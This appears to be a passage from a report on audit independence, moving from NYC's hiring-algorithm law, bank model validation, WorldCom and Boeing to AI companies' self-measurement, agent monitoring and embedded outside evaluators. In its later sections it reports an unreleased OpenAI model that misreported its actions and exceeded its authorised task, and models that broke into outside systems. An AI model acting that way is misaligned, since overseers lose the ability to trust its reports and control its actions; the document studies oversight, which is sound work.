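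Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some may have been right. One employer reported using automated tools elsewhere but avoiding them for jobs in New York because of the law.

Even the published audits don't give a reliable picture of bias. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8, but in interviews for a related study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer took down a report with two results below 0.8 before the students began their search. When companies choose which audits the public sees, the problem is the same as when they choose which payments their auditor sees.

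An employer can have good financial reasons to withhold an audit. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants or federal regulators bring a much more expensive discrimination case. A fine was also very unlikely, because the law relied on complaints and gave the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no power to investigate on its own initiative. Applicants had little way of knowing they had grounds to complain, and *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints as of its publication.

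The city also largely left it to auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The law puts the duty on employers, but most of them lease the software from a vendor, so neither the employer nor its auditor normally has access to the underlying system and training data.

The city lets a vendor pool hiring data from several employers for one audit. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that pooling obscures the differences between employers and between jobs. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply to each of two employers. One employer's tool advances 50 men and 30 women, and the other's advances 30 men and 50 women. Each tool has an impact ratio of 0.6, but the pooled data show 80 men and 80 women advancing, for a perfect ratio of 1.

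In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. Among 32 companies, the department had found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's team found 17 that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

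The Comptroller's announcement, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), states that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. *Null Compliance* had described these cases as impossible to judge from outside. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better complaint handling won't help much while applicants can't tell whether an employer is covered by the law.

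A better law could require every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses and explain any exemption it claims. The city could then check a random sample of those exemptions. Without a list of claimed exemptions, the city has nothing to sample, and nobody can calculate what share of employers comply.

### Who checks the auditors

Accreditation is the usual way to keep bad auditors out of a market. An accreditation body checks an auditor's qualifications and methods, then issues a certificate that it can withdraw. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of AI companies, with several levels of certificate and extra certificates for specialities. Koivula and Tlaie also want formal accreditation, based on standards that specify how to conduct an assessment and how much evidence is enough.

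Gujarat's auditors were already certified, and the members of each team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. They reported false readings because they lacked an incentive to report the truth, and checking qualifications doesn't detect that. The regulator could withdraw a certificate for false reports, but its review of the reports was mostly a formality, so the chance of detection was close to zero. By the deterrence formula, even a severe penalty has little effect when detection is that unlikely.

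An inspection body checks finished audits. In American finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates them and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI auditing, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Revoking accreditation may be hard in practice while qualified auditors are scarce, because each firm that loses it leaves more companies without an auditor.

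An inspector who reads only the auditor's report and working papers can find missing steps and conclusions that don't follow from the evidence. Fabricated readings might still look orderly, so the inspector has to repeat part of the work to find them, as the colleges did in Gujarat and the Comptroller's team did when it reviewed the 32 companies again.

The inspection body also needs independent funding. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for studies of audit quality. If most of the money came from AI companies, the inspection body would have the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the companies they audit.

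Inspectors can also become corrupt, and adding another layer of inspection doesn't remove that possibility. But each layer needs to check only a sample of the one below, so the number of checks falls quickly. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated 20 of every 100 readings. If a second college repeated a random fifth of those, only 4 readings in 100 would need a third visit.

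## Checks inside the organisation that builds the system

Outside auditors often arrive after the company has made the important decisions. By the time one examines a payments service, the company may have chosen how to recognise a retried payment, built the code around that choice and announced a launch date. An engineer on the company's own quality team could have questioned the choice in the first week. She knows which parts of the system worry the developers and can get an explanation from them the same afternoon. She might also persuade the company to postpone the launch before any customer pays twice.

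But she is an employee. If the head of the payments division controls her promotion and her team's budget, she has neither managerial nor financial independence. Moving her to another team doesn't help if both teams answer to him. NASA's Marshall center had this problem before the Challenger accident. Banks and corporate auditors have therefore tried to change who internal checkers report to and who has to act on what they find.

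### How banks challenge their own models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they might lose on investments. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk that such a model is wrong or that a bank misuses it. Bankers know it as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017 and includes the text in its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024).

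A guiding principle for checking a bank's models is "effective challenge", which means that objective, well-informed people criticise a model and get it changed where necessary. These people need incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives are better when they are separate from the developers and their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. Competence includes knowing the bank's business as well as the mathematics. Influence means having the rank, authority and support from senior management to make sure somebody fixes the problem.

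The people who validate a model should generally be neither its developers nor its users, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Users are poor critics of a model because traders, for example, are less likely to complain when it understates their risk than when it overstates it. Developers may do some of the testing, but an independent party has to review their work critically. Validators can take their findings to more senior managers, and the bank should reject a model whose faults are too serious to fix. The guidance suggests judging validators' influence by looking for cases in which the bank changed a model because of their findings.

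Banks also back-test their models by comparing forecasts with what later happened, a check that depends less on anyone's opinion. Suppose a model estimates the daily loss that a bank should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. Over 250 trading days, about a year, we would expect two or three larger losses. If the model were correct and the days were independent, ten or more would occur in only about one year in 4,000.

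Separate validators did not prevent a costly mistake at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, was exceeding a risk limit and wanted a new model that would roughly halve its estimated risk. A separate review group approved the model. The bank acknowledged in the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) that the investment office had pressed for a quick decision, and that this may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. Staff copied data into the model's spreadsheets by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which lowered the risk estimate. The model made a growing position look safer than it was, though it was not the only cause of the office's losses of about $6 billion that year.

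In April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and standing. But the agencies now say that good validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the organisation is structured. This is partly a change of emphasis, since the 2011 guidance already advised judging independence by actions and outcomes.

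The change in legal weight is larger. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the new guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 version as if it had the force of law. The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them. Until the agencies act on that information, a bank that has an AI agent write its payments service has to rely on its general risk management.

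### Auditors who answer to the board

Internal auditors are further from the work than validators. Under the revised bank guidance, they generally check whether the validation is rigorous and whether staff follow the bank's policies, rather than repeating the validation. The *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, require the chief auditor to report directly to the board. The board oversees the managers, so an auditor who reports to it can criticise a manager without that manager's permission.

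The value of giving internal auditors access to the board became clear in 2002 at WorldCom, an American telephone company. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, reported for most purposes to the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan. Her team discovered that the company had been recording running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. Sullivan asked her to delay the audit. She went instead to the chairman of the board's audit committee, and later that month WorldCom announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion. The company's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had not caught the fraud. The *Report of Investigation by the Special Investigative Committee of the Board of Directors of WorldCom* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) describes these events, but it also shows that the false entries had begun more than a year earlier. Internal audit had spent most of its time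 on the efficiency of operations and had left the financial statements mainly to Andersen.

Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, adapted internal auditing to AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Their audit has five stages that run alongside development:

1. In scoping, the auditors work out what the product is for and whom it might harm.
2. In mapping, they identify the people involved and who made which decisions.
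3. In artifact collection, they gather documents about the data, the model and how the team built them.
4. In testing, they look for failures and estimate how likely and how serious each one is.
5. In reflection, they compare the results with the organisation's stated principles and draw up a plan for fixing the problems.

Each stage produces documents that let a later reader reconstruct why the team made a decision, which is hard for an outsider who sees only the finished product. But the main standard is the organisation's own principles, so a company with weak principles could pass. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and treated internal audit as one check among several.

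"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" sets out five stages for an internal audit, but none of them protects an auditor whose criticism leads to a dispute with their employer. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, led Google's ethical AI team and soon faced such disputes. Gebru left in December 2020 after managers asked her to withdraw another paper, on the risks of large language models. She said that Google had fired her, while Google said that it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying that she had broken its code of conduct.

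Later work paid more attention to reporting lines. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls for regular assessments involving outside assessors or internal experts who did not develop the system. *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2024) proposes that AI companies set up audit teams that are independent of senior management and report to the board on whether the company's risk management works. The teams could also receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett presents setting up these teams as an obvious first step that might not be sufficient.

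### How Boeing employees came to approve the 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one such sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft is safe, but American law lets it delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work. Boeing paid them and supervised their careers, but they acted for the FAA when they judged whether a design met the rules. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020) that the FAA at first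 delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to this group. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that Boeing did not send certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not know about it. That year Boeing also asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

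Boeing had a financial reason to make the change seem small. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft (2020) described a contract in which Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

The committee also found that Boeing's internal checkers had noticed some of the problems that later contributed to the crashes. In 2016, more than two years before the crashes, one of the employees acting for the FAA asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. His colleagues dismissed these concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and he did not pass them on to the FAA. In the terms of the bank guidance, he was competent to challenge the design but had too little influence to change it.

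A 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the committee suggests why such employees might keep quiet. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey doesn't show how many decisions the pressure changed, but a checker who is afraid to report pressure may also be afraid to report a fault. The inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021) that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that these employees were independent enough.

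In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees but changed the terms. The FAA's acting head had told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Under the Act, the FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act on the FAA's behalf. Those employees can contact the FAA directly, and managers may not interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot's input. For critical features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the approval.

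The law also required an expert panel to review companies with this delegated power. In its February 2024 report on Boeing, the panel found that a reorganisation had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere or retaliate. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. A ban on interference is hard to enforce when a manager can punish someone with a slightly smaller pay rise and give another reason for it.

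### AI companies that measure themselves

AI companies now publish measurements of how much their models contribute to building the next generation. The size of that contribution matters to people outside the companies because AI that speeds up its own development could leave them less time to respond to new risks. But CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

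In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is based on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4, which counts as leading, as AI completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

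Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Readers can check what the levels mean and whether the headline matches the definition. As defined, "leads" doesn't mean that Claude chooses the research, though the word could suggest it. But without the records, readers can't repeat the ratings or find out whether they omit unrecorded work.

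Claude was also the rater, so if it tends to mistake close direction for light supervision, the 26% is too high. The change from February to August may be more reliable than that figure, because a rater that makes the same error in both months can still detect a change, provided the rater, its instructions and the kinds of records stayed much the same. Having people outside Anthropic rate a random sample of the same tasks would help.

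It is hard to say whether Anthropic would prefer the number to be too high or too low. A high figure makes its product look impressive, but also supports its argument that AI development is moving too fast. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic later gave internal data to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an outside assessment of Anthropic's pace, and that the assessment was published with heavy redactions.

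The same announcement described how Anthropic checks its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened every action before it happened and blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system looked for problems afterwards. It flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person.

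Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts in 1,000, which implies that people saw about one transcript in every one to two million. That may be a sensible use of their time if the monitors rank cases well. But Anthropic can't tell from the number of blocked actions how many harmful ones got through. To estimate that, it would have to examine a random sample of the transcripts its monitors passed.

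OpenAI set itself a target and then judged whether it had met it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it declared that it had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

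That disclosure is helpful because it makes the claim less impressive. It also shows how much the claim depends on the words "under human direction", since an intern who needs an occasional hint and one who needs rescuing halfway through could both meet the definition. Readers can compare the claim with the definition, but OpenAI took the tasks from its own research and decided what counted as a success. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, in which expert reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, is only a rough outside comparison, because the agents worked on open-ended questions and OpenAI claimed success only on well-defined tasks.

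### When an internal check stops a release

Internal measurements can also lead a company to act against its immediate interests. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests, it misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

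This kind of error is particularly serious in a system designed to work with less supervision. The company with the payments service relies on its agent's report to decide what else to check. If the agent also changed the refund rules and didn't report it, nobody would know to check them. OpenAI's testers could compare the model's reports with its recorded actions before any customer depended on them. An outside auditor hired after the release would have been too late to prevent the harm.

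OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is better evidence than a favourable test result would be, because it meant giving up a product a day before the company's annual developer conference. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. But OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to do so. Two of its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, and another had gained access to an Australian health database, so a further incident involving a released product could have been very expensive.

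Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's decision to cancel the release how strict its standard is. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and communicating what it had done. She told the Wall Street Journal that it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report didn't identify them. We also don't know how many earlier models passed narrowly, because a borderline release usually looks like any other launch.

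The case also does not establish how independent OpenAI's safety staff are. If senior managers agreed with them, it did not test whether the staff could have stopped the release alone. At WorldCom, the reporting line to the board mattered because Cooper and Sullivan disagreed.

A company that decides not to release a model can still use it internally. Jain said that development should be safe wherever it happens, but that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation, so a model can do harm before customers have access to it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the models companies use internally and how they make safety decisions, as well as the products they sell.

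## Outside auditors at AI developers: access, publication and law

Anyone can test a released AI model by using it the way a customer would. But an outside auditor needs access to a company's records and staff to find out how the company uses a model it hasn't released, or why it judged the model safe. The company controls both, so the auditor has to decide how far to trust what the company provides.

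### What the auditor takes on trust

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important.

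Suppose an AI company claims that a monitor screens every action its internal agents take. At AAL-1, an auditor might test a copy of the monitor and take the company's word that it uses the same version. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the logs and question the engineers who run the monitor. But if some agents ran on machines that sent nothing to the logs, and the engineers kept quiet about them, the auditor could easily miss them. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be able to find those agents even if the company tried to hide them.

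Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI, which they define as models and systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two higher levels are not yet feasible, so no outside audit can currently rule out serious deception by an AI company.

An audit also goes out of date, because a company can retrain a model or change the software around it within days of the audit. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire when any of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically reassess things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes daily.

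### From promises to contracts

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups use their own methods to test early versions of its models before release. These tests show what a model can do, but they reveal little about how the company trained it or what the company's agents do on internal systems. Embedded evaluators can see more of this because they work inside the company.

On 12 September 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and within days OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

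The contracts were harder to settle. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, which cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

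Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

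The companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* page describes two security incidents at the non-profit in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information.

A company's secrets can be useful to both competitors and auditors. For instance, knowing how much computing power a company uses to train its agents helps a rival plan and helps an auditor judge how quickly the agents may improve. A company with broad rights to redact can therefore remove the evidence for a finding while leaving the finding in place.

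### The terms of autumn 2026

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public. Those in the third get employee-like access and similar publication rights. METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first. Anthropic hired the consulting company Accenture in September, but said its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited rights.

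On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Mowshowitz's AI newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises each organisation's task. A dash in the table means that no account cited in this section gives that term.

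| Evaluator | Task | Access to systems and staff | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At Anthropic** | | | | |
| METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, with some exclusions | None | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | – | Needs approval |
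| Accenture (Faculty) | Attacking models to expose flaws, and testing their behaviour and safeguards | Described in September as comparable to an employee's; details then unsettled | Anthropic pays | More limited than METR's |
| **At OpenAI** | | | | |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from that run | None | – |
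| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and data; OpenAI chooses the staff | – | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | – | – |
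| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | – | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to what the two chief executives promised. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and access to internal tools. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

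Nobody else at METR can see what the six members of the embedded team see, not even researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it also means fewer of METR's experts can spot an error in the team's analysis.

OpenAI's agreement with METR lets METR set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run. But Mother Jones notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. METR had argued that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

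OpenAI's November agreements provide less than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz comes to the same conclusion but still welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the partners are credible. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase. Anthropic's record is also mixed, because so far only METR has the generous terms, and SecureBio needs permission to publish.

### Whom the evaluators can talk to

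Apollo has a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI decides in advance which employees the team may talk to. If another employee approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

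The confirmation rule has some merit, since employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But employees often know about problems that are never written down. If Boeing had chosen whom an outside evaluator could interview, it might well have left out the employee who questioned the 737 MAX's flight-control software. An OpenAI employee with a similar concern could not discuss it in depth with Apollo without the company finding out.

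Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

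Both companies also choose which organisations to invite as evaluators, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can often approve each member of the research team. Mother Jones is not neutral, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Any approval right lets a company reject a researcher who has criticised it, even if the contract guarantees researchers' freedom to publish.

### Who pays the evaluators

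Anthropic pays Accenture directly, the same arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justified this by citing the importance and urgency of the work, and said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work.

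According to Clubic's summary, Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include holding no stake in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. An evaluator that Anthropic pays directly seems unlikely to fully meet the second condition. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but the unit that does the evaluations may depend heavily on it.

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter that set out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should not do other significant business with them, and its payment should not depend on its findings. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, as Anthropic noted in a post quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns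 with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Whether Accenture meets the condition on other business depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic and its competitors. A finding that Anthropic's models were unsafe could also hurt sales of AI consulting in general.

Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations. In August it announced it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. They are valuable to a research group, and a company could withdraw them. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it accepts no funding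 from AI companies or their executives.

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But the main readers of its work will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like a contractor's. The work may make OpenAI's models safer without telling the public much about them.

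Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Independent funding doesn't remove this pressure, because an evaluator still can't do the work if the company withdraws access.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most substantial result of deep access so far is METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded evaluation programme and is separate from it. The assessment is therefore evidence of what access can achieve, but it doesn't test the October terms.

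METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its description of the data, which covered:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- computing power used in training, and improvements in how efficiently Anthropic trained its models
- staff numbers, surveys, and the volume of code that employees produced
- about 15 interviews with key staff, within an agreed scope that left out particularly sensitive topics

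In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share information that it considered too sensitive.

METR's central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the other evidence as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

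METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and progress without AI would be roughly 1.2 times as fast as before.

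In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported a far larger effect, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into them.

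Even if the answers were accurate, the company could be moving much less than 12 times as fast. Suppose a project's time is split equally between coding and waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes $0.5/12 + 0.5 \approx 0.54$ of its former time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast.

The measurement could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, where performance may improve faster than on other work, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look better. But METR may have underestimated the effect if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the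 possible obstacles changed several times as more data arrived.

### Checking METR's estimate against Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had published lower numbers. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR explained that its figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

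These numbers don't contradict each other. The September figure was a minimum, and 1.5 is also the lower bound of METR's confidence interval. The estimates are also based on different sets of models, and Anthropic finished training its newest unreleased model in September or October. The 26% of research that Anthropic says Claude "leads" isn't comparable to any of these numbers, because it measures who does the work rather than how quickly the models improve.

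METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An auditor without access to the internal data could not have established this.

Outside reviewers can also catch weak reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered poor evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The conclusion may still have been correct.

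### Redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose how much those conclusions depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

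Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models can argue that the pace has hardly changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, and METR's data on them included scores from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. METR could examine sample tasks and answers, which readers can't do, but an auditor at AAL-4 would also have to rule out that the company had given it false scores.

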